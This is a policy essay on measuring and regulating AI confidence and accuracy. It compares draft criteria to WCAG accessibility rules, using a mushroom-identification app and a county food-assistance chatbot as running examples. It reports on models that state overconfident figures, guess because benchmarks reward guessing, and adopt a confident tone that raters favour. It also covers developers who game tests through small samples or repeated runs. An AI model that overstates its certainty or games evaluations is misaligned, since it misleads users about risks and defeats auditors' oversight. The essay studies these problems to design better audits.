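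The system in the example stated 90 percent confidence and was right 85 percent of the time. Whether this gap counts as a failure depends on the number of answers. The usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of answers.

| Answers at 90% confidence | Right | Margin | Plausible range | Verdict on the stated 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
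| 400 | 85% | 3.5 points | 81.5–88.5% | Fails |
| 100 | 85% | 7 points | 78–92% | Can't decide |

A system that is right 90 percent of the time has about a one in a thousand chance of getting 340 or fewer answers right out of 400. Its chance of getting 85 or fewer right out of 100 is about 7 percent, which is too high to justify accusing the developer of overstating the system's confidence. About 200 answers given at 90 percent confidence are enough for a score of 85 percent to rule out a true accuracy of 90 percent.

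If the rule doesn't set a minimum number of test answers, a developer with an overconfident system has a good reason to test as few as possible. The minimum has to apply to each confidence level, because a test of 1,000 answers might include only a few given with 99 percent confidence.

Small samples can also make a well-calibrated system look poorly calibrated. If a perfectly calibrated system gives 100 answers at 90 percent confidence, the number it gets right will differ from 90 by about 2.4 on average. A regulator that allowed a maximum ECE of 0.02 would fail it about 40 percent of the time.

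### What a benchmark score measures

The formula for the margin assumes that each answer is separate evidence, but testers often ask a system the same questions several times. Suppose the mushroom app is run ten times on the same 200 photographs and identifies the same 184 correctly each time. The developer then has 1,840 right answers out of 2,000, and the formula gives a margin of 1.2 points instead of 3.8, even though the repeat runs added no information about how the app would do on other photographs.

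NIST's *New Report*, which introduced the technical publication AI 800-3 in February 2026, separates two meanings of accuracy on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. Benchmark accuracy is performance on those exact questions, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider population of similar questions. In the mushroom example, ten identical runs leave almost no doubt about benchmark accuracy, but generalized accuracy remains uncertain because another 200 photographs might have been harder.

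A buyer nearly always wants to know generalized accuracy, because users will ask about mushrooms that aren't in the benchmark. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without a significant difference in generalized accuracy. A developer could therefore claim a real lead on a published test that does little to predict which product will make fewer mistakes for customers.

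NIST also demonstrated a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each system's ability. When NIST applied it to 22 language models, it often gave narrower margins than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to disclose. It can also show differences between tests with the same average score. The language models averaged about 83 percent both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Their results on repeated attempts at the same question were fairly consistent for the table problems but varied more for the arguments.

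A separate NIST draft guide covers everything from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and describes its practices as voluntary. In July, NAAIMES, an international network for AI evaluation that includes the United States, the EU and the UK, built on that draft in its *Best Practice* (2026). NAAIMES tells testers to weigh the number of questions and attempts against the cost, and to check automated grading against human judgements. Its guide does not cover how to interpret the results, which a regulator would need most.

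### Asking again, and asking differently

Asking an AI system each question only once can hide a good deal of unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture are not steaming. The questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original and three variants that change details such as names, order or layout but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times.

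The researchers used those six attempts to calculate the chance that four attempts picked at random would all be right. If a model got a question right five times out of six, its single-try score is 83 percent, but its score for four attempts is 33 percent, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no mistake. The strictest measure requires four right answers to each of the four versions, or 16 right answers with no mistakes.

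| Model | One try | Same question, four times | Four versions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on the strictest measure, which requires all 16 answers to be correct. The gap widens partly because small error rates add up over 16 answers, but a developer can't calculate the strict score from the single-try score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were independent, its strict score would be 0.978^16, or 70 percent. Its actual score is 92.4 percent because the same few questions account for most of the failures.

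Rewording a question exposes failures that repeating it misses. Among the 12 best models, in 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failure, the model failed on only one of the four versions of the question and answered the other three correctly every time. A tester who used only one version of each question would often have missed the failure.

Kelly and colleagues treated each group of four as a unit when they calculated their margins. For Claude Opus 5.5's single-try score, this gives a margin of 2.6 points either way. Counting all 3,264 answers as separate evidence would have given a misleadingly small margin of about one point.

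These error rates don't apply to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. People working without tools got 90.8 percent of the original questions right on one try, but nobody tested them on the variants. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 percent of attempts, and counting those refusals as correct would raise its strictest score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent.

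The error rate a developer should report depends on how the system will be used. Someone who asks about one mushroom mainly cares how often the system is wrong on a single try. A company that lets a system process thousands of similar invoices unsupervised needs to know how often the system will get the same task right on every attempt.

### How well current models are calibrated

Error rates have received more attention than confidence. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) pointed out that the draft guide didn't mention asking systems for their confidence and comparing it with outcomes. Researchers have made such comparisons, mostly on models that have since been replaced.

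ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 private questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute for each question, scored 0.105. Guessing at random among the four options and always stating 25 percent would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, even though it was one of Google's newer models.

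Calibration also varied with the type of question. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on mathematics. On questions they had no way of answering, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day, the better models stated 25 percent confidence but were right more often than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on questions about moving objects and about exact words from well-known books. A single calibration score for a general-purpose chatbot would average over these differences.

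ECE is an average, so it also doesn't show at which confidence levels a model's errors occur. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on filling gaps in proofs and found none of them well calibrated. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 tied for the lowest ECE, 0.12, but at the highest confidence level GPT-5.2's calibration error was 0.008 and Gemini 3.1's was 0.12. A user who relied only on the most confident answers would have been much safer with GPT-5.2.

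*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) found a similar difference on a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6-sol's stated confidence averaged 97.9 percent, and 97.1 percent of its answers were correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence averaged 97.8 percent, but 84.3 percent of its answers were correct.

Sánchez, who works for the AI company Toryx, also tested six models on searching a folder of financial documents padded with irrelevant material. They were right 92 to 100 percent of the time when a question needed two linked look-ups, but only 38 to 71 percent when it needed five. He reports that models' stated confidence is the same whether their answers are right or wrong, so a confidence figure that fits the short searches would be far too high for the long ones. The results for five look-ups come from only seven questions, and an audit found that several of the study's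 conclusions depended on how its grading program marked the answers.

A model can also be badly overconfident about problems it hasn't tried yet. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open math problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50 percent chance of solving. The researchers removed 13 that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. For the other 87, the model's average predicted chance of success was 61.7 percent, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

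The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513 and its Brier score was 0.351. Stating 10 percent for every problem would have given a better Brier score of about 0.093. The design exaggerates the overconfidence somewhat, because a model that picks problems by its own high estimates is bound to pick many that it has overestimated. The predictions were still useful for choosing where to start, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 percent or more and 5 of the other 70.

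Faulty answer keys can distort all of these results. Suppose a system reports 98 percent confidence and is right 98 percent of the time, but 5 percent of the answers in the key are wrong. Its measured accuracy falls to about 93 percent and its measured error rate more than triples, so it looks overconfident. When the Princeton researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every system's confidence matched its results better.

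### How training and scoring reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces confident mistakes to how developers train and grade models. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and it learns little from a fact that appears only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

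Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain, but most benchmarks discourage this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for that answer. A model that guesses will sometimes be right, so it will outscore an otherwise identical model that declines to answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*, and telling it that a wrong answer loses *t* / (1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*), which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*.

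The 1,000 answers from the earlier example show how much the scoring matters.

| | Answers everything | Declines the 600 at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 640 | 340 |
| Wrong | 360 | 60 |
| Score with no penalty | 640 | 340 |
| Score with a three-point penalty | −440 | 160 |

The cautious system scores clearly higher than the other when wrong answers are penalised, but only about half as high when they aren't. An auditor could repeat the test at several thresholds and check whether the system declines to answer more often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and testing it doesn't require the system to state its confidence as a percentage. The right threshold depends on the harm a mistake would do, so 75 percent might suit a trivia game but would be dangerously low for judging whether a mushroom is edible.

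This helps explain why models guess, but it is a weaker explanation for why they overstate their confidence. A model that guesses and states 20 percent confidence loses nothing on a benchmark that marks only the answer. Some models were also fairly well calibrated in ffrench-Constant's test despite years of such benchmarks. Human preferences may cause part of the overconfidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent ones to hedged ones, so training rewards a confident tone.

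### How people read confidence

Even a well-calibrated system can mislead people if it expresses its confidence in words. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". They had all agreed on the wording, but when Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

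Publishing a definition of a probability phrase does not ensure that readers will interpret it as intended. The UN's climate panel defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 percent. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that people reading the panel's sentences took such phrases to mean much less extreme probabilities than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Printing the numerical range beside the words brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

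People also judge a chatbot's answer by its style. In 2025 Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were right.

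Hedging also varies between companies' models. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39 percent of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. The researchers didn't examine correct answers, so Anthropic's models may hedge just as often when they are right. Someone who switches chatbots can't assume that "I think" means the same thing from both.

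Numbers remove that ambiguity but can sound absurd in conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of someone's birthday, where "I don't know" would be more useful. Someone deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat would probably want both the words and the number.

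## Applying the accessibility model to AI requirements, part by part

A law that required the mushroom app to show both the words and the number would also have to specify how to check the number. W3C's drafters did something similar when they turned the need for image descriptions into criterion 1.1.1. Drafting two AI criteria the same way, one for a disclosure and one for an uncertainty figure, is a good test of how far their method applies to AI.

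### A disclosure criterion

Suppose a county puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about food assistance. The income limits change every year, so residents need to know whether the chatbot has the current ones. A draft criterion could be:

> The first screen of the chat shows, as text, the exact version of the model in use, the latest date of the model's training material, and the date the county last confirmed both facts.

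Many developers already publish that training date as a "knowledge cutoff". A program can check that all three items are on the first screen as text, not as a picture, and that the confirmation is recent. People have to judge whether a resident using a phone would notice the items. A tester would need the developer's records to confirm the training date.

The county can meet this criterion and still mislead residents. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that a single cutoff date may hide large differences in how current a model is from one task to another. A model with a cutoff of June 2026 may have learned from thousands of that month's news stories but from no food-assistance guidance later than 2024. The notice would be accurate, and a resident would wrongly take it to cover this year's income limits. A revised criterion could replace the training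 date with a test result:

> The first screen shows the year of the latest food-assistance rules on which this version of the model correctly answered at least 45 of 50 new test questions. It also shows the date of the test. Earlier notices stay online at permanent addresses.

The same chatbot would now have to display "2024". Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) give a general argument for this kind of change in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*. Disclosures work best when people can understand, act on and verify them, and facts about how a system performs are more useful for a decision than facts about how it was built. Researchers still can't reliably predict how training data will affect a model's behaviour. Meta, for example, trained a language model on carefully selected scientific publications, but it generated false scientific information.

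The permanent addresses are a response to problems under New York City's hiring law. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every bias audit they could find under that law, 116 audits in 44 reports. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours on this, partly because employers put the audits in different places and formats. Some employers and auditors posted the latest annual audit at the previous one's address, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved it properly.

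The revised criterion still depends on someone writing fair questions that the developer hasn't seen. Residents may also ignore the notice, as they ignore cookie notices, which Guha and colleagues cite as an example of disclosure fatigue. The county could reduce that risk by repeating the year beside any answer that contains an income limit.

### An uncertainty criterion

A criterion for the mushroom app's confidence figure needs more parts.

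| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Task | Judging from a phone photograph whether a wild mushroom is edible |
| Sample | At least 400 answers that the app gives with 90 percent confidence, on photographs new to its developer |
| Scoring rule | The share of those answers that are right |
| Threshold | The 95 percent range around that share lies entirely above 85 percent |
| Retest trigger | Any change to the model or its instructions, or 12 months since the last test |

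A program can count the answers, score them against a key, calculate the range and compare the tested version with the one on sale. Experts have to write the key, preferably by examining the actual mushrooms, because some species look alike in photographs. People also have to judge whether the photographs resemble the ones that users take. The threshold tests only whether the app's stated confidence roughly matches how often it is right. Even if that match is exact, the app will misidentify one in ten of the mushrooms it names with 90 percent confidence, which is far too often for people deciding whether to eat them.

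The threshold also makes the developer prove its claim. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and drops it only on strong evidence. A regulator could presume that the app complies, and fail it only if the whole range lies below the stated 90 percent. Under the draft, the regulator instead presumes that the app doesn't comply until the whole range lies above 85 percent.

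| Answers tested | Right | Plausible range | If the regulator presumes compliance | If the developer must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 83–95% | Pass | Fail |
| 400 | 89% | 86–92% | Pass | Pass |
| 100 | 84% | 77–91% | Pass | Fail |
| 400 | 84% | 80–88% | Fail | Fail |

If the regulator presumes compliance, the developer of the weaker app passes by testing less. Under the draft, even a good developer has a reason to test more. An app that is right exactly 90 percent of the time would fail more than half of tests with 100 answers, but only about one in ten tests with 400. The extra testing is still a burden on honest developers, especially small companies.

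New York City's law requires enough data for a "statistically significant" bias audit but doesn't specify what the auditor should presume about the hiring tool. Cen and Alur explain that if the auditor presumes the tool is unbiased, data can refute that presumption but never confirm it, so an employer with a fair tool can't tell when it has supplied enough data.

A developer could still pass the draft criterion without helping anyone who picks mushrooms.

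| How to pass | Revision that prevents it |
|---|---|
| Never state 90 percent confidence, so that the criterion doesn't apply | Test every confidence level the app uses |
| State the same average figure for every mushroom | Also require a better Brier score than the average would get |
| Test mostly on species that are easy to recognise | Have an independent body choose the photographs, and report poisonous species separately |
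| Run 20 tests and submit the best one | Register every test in advance and count them all |

Repeated testing raises the chance of passing at least once by more than one might expect. An app that is right only 85 percent of the time has about a 4 percent chance of passing any one test, but a slightly better than even chance of passing at least one of 20.

With these revisions the criterion is fairly hard to cheat, but it covers only one task for one kind of app, whereas Criterion 1.1.1 covers nearly every image on every website. A general-purpose chatbot would need a separate uncertainty test for each important use, and somebody would have to decide which uses count as important.

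### Criteria, levels and dated versions

Both revised drafts leave developers free to choose their methods, as WCAG's criteria do. The mushroom app's developer could get its confidence figure from token probabilities or from asking the model ten times, and could later switch to a better method without a change in the law. Separating criteria from techniques therefore works well for AI too, but AI has no equivalent of W3C's library of documented techniques. *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich, 2022) found that AI policies set goals for transparency and left technologists to work out how to reach them.

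American lending rules are more concrete. A lender that refuses a loan must give a specific reason from a standard numbered list, such as "U4: Too many recently opened accounts with balances". An applicant can understand that reason and act on it, although only the lender's data can confirm that it was the real one.

WCAG's levels rank how much a page must do, and an AI rule could copy them. Level A might require the mushroom app's developer to publish the measured accuracy at each confidence level, and Level AA might add the threshold. But readers also need to know how thoroughly anyone checked those figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most capable systems. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out serious deception. Level 1 matches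 the best current practice. The paper recommends Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and describes Levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible.

A dated standard gives AI developers the same fair notice it gives a county, but test questions stop being useful sooner than web page criteria do, because developers eventually see the questions. A law could fix the five parts of the criterion and let a named body replace the photographs every year. New photographs could make the test harder without a vote, so that body would have to keep the difficulty steady and publish its method. WCAG has a milder version of this problem, because the pages it links to can change.

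pawn002, the blogger who criticised WCAG's contrast formula, wants AI standards to have sunset clauses, which end a rule on a set date unless someone renews it, and a named process for replacing a test when better evidence appears. The replacement process is the better idea. New standards often arrive late, and a sunset clause could leave no rule at all in the meantime. Guha and colleagues describe how the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the FBI began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967. The standard on fingerprint ridges followed in 1986, and one that let different live scanners work together in 1993.

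### Statements, samples and assertions

The AI counterpart of an accessibility statement would be a public list of known failures. A warning such as "This app sometimes mistakes young death caps for edible mushrooms" would help a user more than an average error rate. But the list could be incomplete, because developers would write their own, as councils do with accessibility statements.

The statement should also include what the developer couldn't measure. Gerchick and colleagues give the example of a hiring tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8, which just satisfies the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US agencies use to spot possible discrimination. If the tool also rejected 20 applicants who didn't give their sex, and all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would be 40 / 120, or 33 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.67.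 Gerchick and colleagues found that, in the published audits, missing data could often hide a ratio below four-fifths.

Regular sampling by a regulator is even more important for AI than for websites, because fewer people will notice a failure and complain. The sampling has to start from a list of the systems in use. New York's agency reviewed only published audits, so employers that had published nothing weren't in the sample. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) adds that the agency had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency has since agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

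American food labels show the risk of requiring disclosure without sampling to check it. Guha and colleagues report that regulators stopped randomly checking the labels' accuracy. In 1994 the US Government Accountability Office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry. A regulator could sample AI answers more cheaply than food, since a program can send a chatbot thousands of questions. The regulator should use ordinary user accounts so that the developer can't give inspectors a better version of the chatbot.

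Assertions about process, as in the WCAG 3 draft, also carry over. A developer could assert that it tested the app with inexperienced mushroom pickers, although outsiders couldn't verify this. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) makes the related point that internal auditors with only restricted access can assess what a policy intends but not whether it works. Assertions are therefore best kept for practices that no test covers.

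### Buyers and plaintiffs

Purchasing rules probably carry over to AI best. A county choosing a chatbot can require every bidder to allow black-box testing, in which the county sends the system questions and records the answers. It can then ask each finalist's chatbot the same 50 questions about food assistance. Guha and colleagues identify purchase as one of the points where AI disclosures are most useful, because the buyer still has a choice. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy frontier AI, especially for health and defence.

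Buyers have less power over the few companies that make the most capable models. A county can refuse one developer's terms, but the next developer's may be no better. Detailed requirements can also favour large vendors that already have staff to meet them. A shared test that counties run themselves would be fairer than a long questionnaire.

Private lawsuits would work for only some AI requirements. A resident can see that the chatbot's version notice is missing, so a law could let residents sue over that, though some lawyers would search for missing notices in bulk, as they do for missing alt text. A false confidence figure is harder to prove, because one wrong answer isn't enough. A plaintiff would need hundreds of the chatbot's answers and an expert answer key to check them against. Regulators and large buyers can afford that, but most people who have been misled cannot.

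### Who holds the evidence

Anyone with a browser can inspect a public web page's code, but much of the evidence about an AI system is on the developer's computers, so an auditor has to negotiate for it. Cen and Alur compare four kinds of access.

| Access to | What an auditor can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which groups or subjects are poorly represented | The same data can produce very different models |
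| Training procedure | What the developer optimised the system for | The same procedure can too |
| Structure of the untrained model | How the parts fit together | Systems with the same structure can behave differently |
| Trained model | How this particular system answers | The developer's reasons remain unknown |

They conclude that auditors need at least black-box access to the trained model. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting every part. Black-box testing reveals few trade secrets, and auditors can use the same test on systems with different designs.

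An auditor can check the revised versions of both draft criteria from the system's answers alone, whereas checking the original disclosure draft required training records. Criteria about behaviour therefore make AI systems more like web pages, which an outsider can test without the owner's help.

But some failures are much easier to understand with access to the system's internals. Around 2017, Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times as much weight as likes. It took until 2019 for the company's data scientists to find that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. A black-box test might have found that posts with angry reactions ranked highly, but an auditor who could see the weights would have known why.

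Greater access also brings risks, because model weights, the learned values that make a model work, are valuable to thieves and competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would read only the conclusions. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, separate auditability from transparency on these grounds. A system can be open to independent evaluation even if the public can't see how it works, provided the developer keeps adequate documentation and logs. They also report that AI developers often treat such documentation as optional, so access may be of little use to an auditor.

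### Errors that users don't notice

A blind person who can't submit a form knows that something is wrong, but someone who reads a fluent, false answer may never find out. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response by accessibility researchers to a US government consultation, warns that AI systems can sound confident when they are wrong. Its example is a system that describes a bus stop in a street photograph that doesn't contain one. A sighted user can check the description against the photograph, but a blind user can't easily do so. The people whom accessibility rules protect may therefore be especially vulnerable to confident errors.

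The difference from websites is one of degree. Web failures can also go unnoticed, since the resident who hears "clinic poster" doesn't know that the picture contained opening hours. And some AI errors do surface later, when a county turns down an applicant who relied on the chatbot's income limit. The county could record those cases and report them with the test results. But if the chatbot wrongly told residents they earned too much and they never applied, only testing would reveal the error.

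### Repairs and updates

Web developers know how to label a form field, but researchers are still working out how to make a general-purpose model's confidence reliable, so a law can't fairly require it yet. A simple correction can partly fix this for a narrow, stable task. If the mushroom app is right on 85 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence, its developer can display 85 percent instead. That correction may fail when users photograph different species or the model changes. A cautious law could therefore require measured results for all important uses, and a threshold only for tasks on which several developers have already met it. For other tasks, the app could display "not tested" to avoid misleading users.

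Updates make any result temporary. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Guha and colleagues, however, warn that developers may delay repairs if every minor update requires a new audit. The draft criterion creates this problem because its trigger is "any change to the model or its instructions".

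It would be better to have a program ask the system 100 secret questions after each update. A large drop in accuracy would trigger the full test of 400 questions, as would a major new version. The short test would miss small declines, and the regulator would need to replace the questions regularly because, as Cen and Alur point out, reusing data across audits weakens the statistical guarantees. Large websites also change constantly, but an auditor can save a copy of a page. An auditor can repeat a test of an AI system only if the developer keeps the old version available.

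Variation in a system's answers to the same question is less of an obstacle, since a tester can ask each question several times and count the repeats as one unit. But the rule has to specify how many times to ask, or two honest auditors will report different results.

### What financial auditing does differently

Financial auditing is the main rival model for AI. Auditors see a company's private books and publish an opinion that investors can rely on without seeing the books. Companies follow one set of standards when they report their finances, and auditors follow another when they check those reports. Web accessibility has a similar pair of documents, WCAG for websites and W3C's audit method for checking them, but accessibility auditors are generally free to use another method.

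After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect American auditors of public companies. Guha and colleagues report that in 2022 the board inspected more than 200 audit firms, reviewed over 800 of their audits, and expected to find deficiencies in 40 percent of those audits. A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion, not that the company's accounts were wrong. The rate is still high for a profession with decades of practice, but academic studies have found that the inspections improve audit quality.

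Two AI audits show why auditors need an inspector. HireVue, which sells hiring software, announced that its product had passed a civil rights audit. According to Guha and colleagues, the company appears to have severely limited the audit's scope, and it let people read the audit only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. Another vendor, Pymetrics, framed the questions that its "neutral third party" auditor answered, and later worked with a political strategy firm to promote New York City's hiring law.

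Randomised trials of environmental audits found that auditors reported more truthfully when they were paid from government funds than when the audited company paid them. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body like the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also propose standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies.

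This model suits the largest developers, whose most important evidence is confidential, but it would be excessive for a two-person company selling a mushroom app. Even for large developers, the model depends on agreed measures. A financial auditor can check revenue against a detailed accounting standard, but AI auditors have no comparable standard for fairness or safety. Good access and independence would make auditors' opinions more honest, but not necessarily more consistent.

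### The case for and against imperfect criteria

Supporters of early rules can point to what happened after rules were adopted. When British officials sent public bodies lists of specific failures, most of the failures they later rechecked were gone. New York City twice delayed its hiring law because companies asked what an audit had to contain, and the final rule then specified the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues could find the weaknesses in 116 audits only because the law had required employers to publish the audits.

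Rules also create work that people can get better at. In a study of American health inspections, inspectors who observed identical conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about whether to cite a major violation. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. WCAG testers also disagree often, so early disagreement among AI auditors would be a reason to train them and test their agreement rather than do without criteria.

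Critics reply that people soon mistake the measure for the goal. pawn002 argues from experience with the contrast tool, whose users learned which colours passed without learning why, and predicts that AI developers will learn to pass benchmarks without getting better at spotting dangerous behaviour. pawn002 also wants people at high risk from AI failures to have seats on the groups that write the standards, since a comment period lets them object but not decide. The argument is one author's and rests mainly on one formula and one workplace, but New York's experience supports part of it. Some news reports said the law required companies to prove their software was free from bias, although it sets no minimum result.

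A rule could limit this damage by restricting how companies describe a passing result. The mushroom app's developer could advertise the exact task, version and result, but could not call the app "certified safe". The US case against accessiBe over its claims about its overlay suggests that regulators can enforce such a limit when the underlying criteria are specific.

It is harder to stop people from neglecting what they can't test. WCAG's drafters dropped a requirement for clear language, and the drafters of AI requirements may favour error rates over harms that develop slowly. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover harms such as addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, but a pass-or-fail test of a single answer would reveal little about a relationship that lasts months. Such harms need expert review and studies of users over time. This work needs its own budget, because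 a regulator with a list of measurable criteria will tend to spend its money on those.

*Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* predicts that regulation will be less effective than research or innovation, because laws change slowly and AI changes fast. This difference in speed is a good reason to keep technical methods out of the law, but a weaker reason to wait for better technology, since many web designers still leave out text alternatives they have long known how to write.
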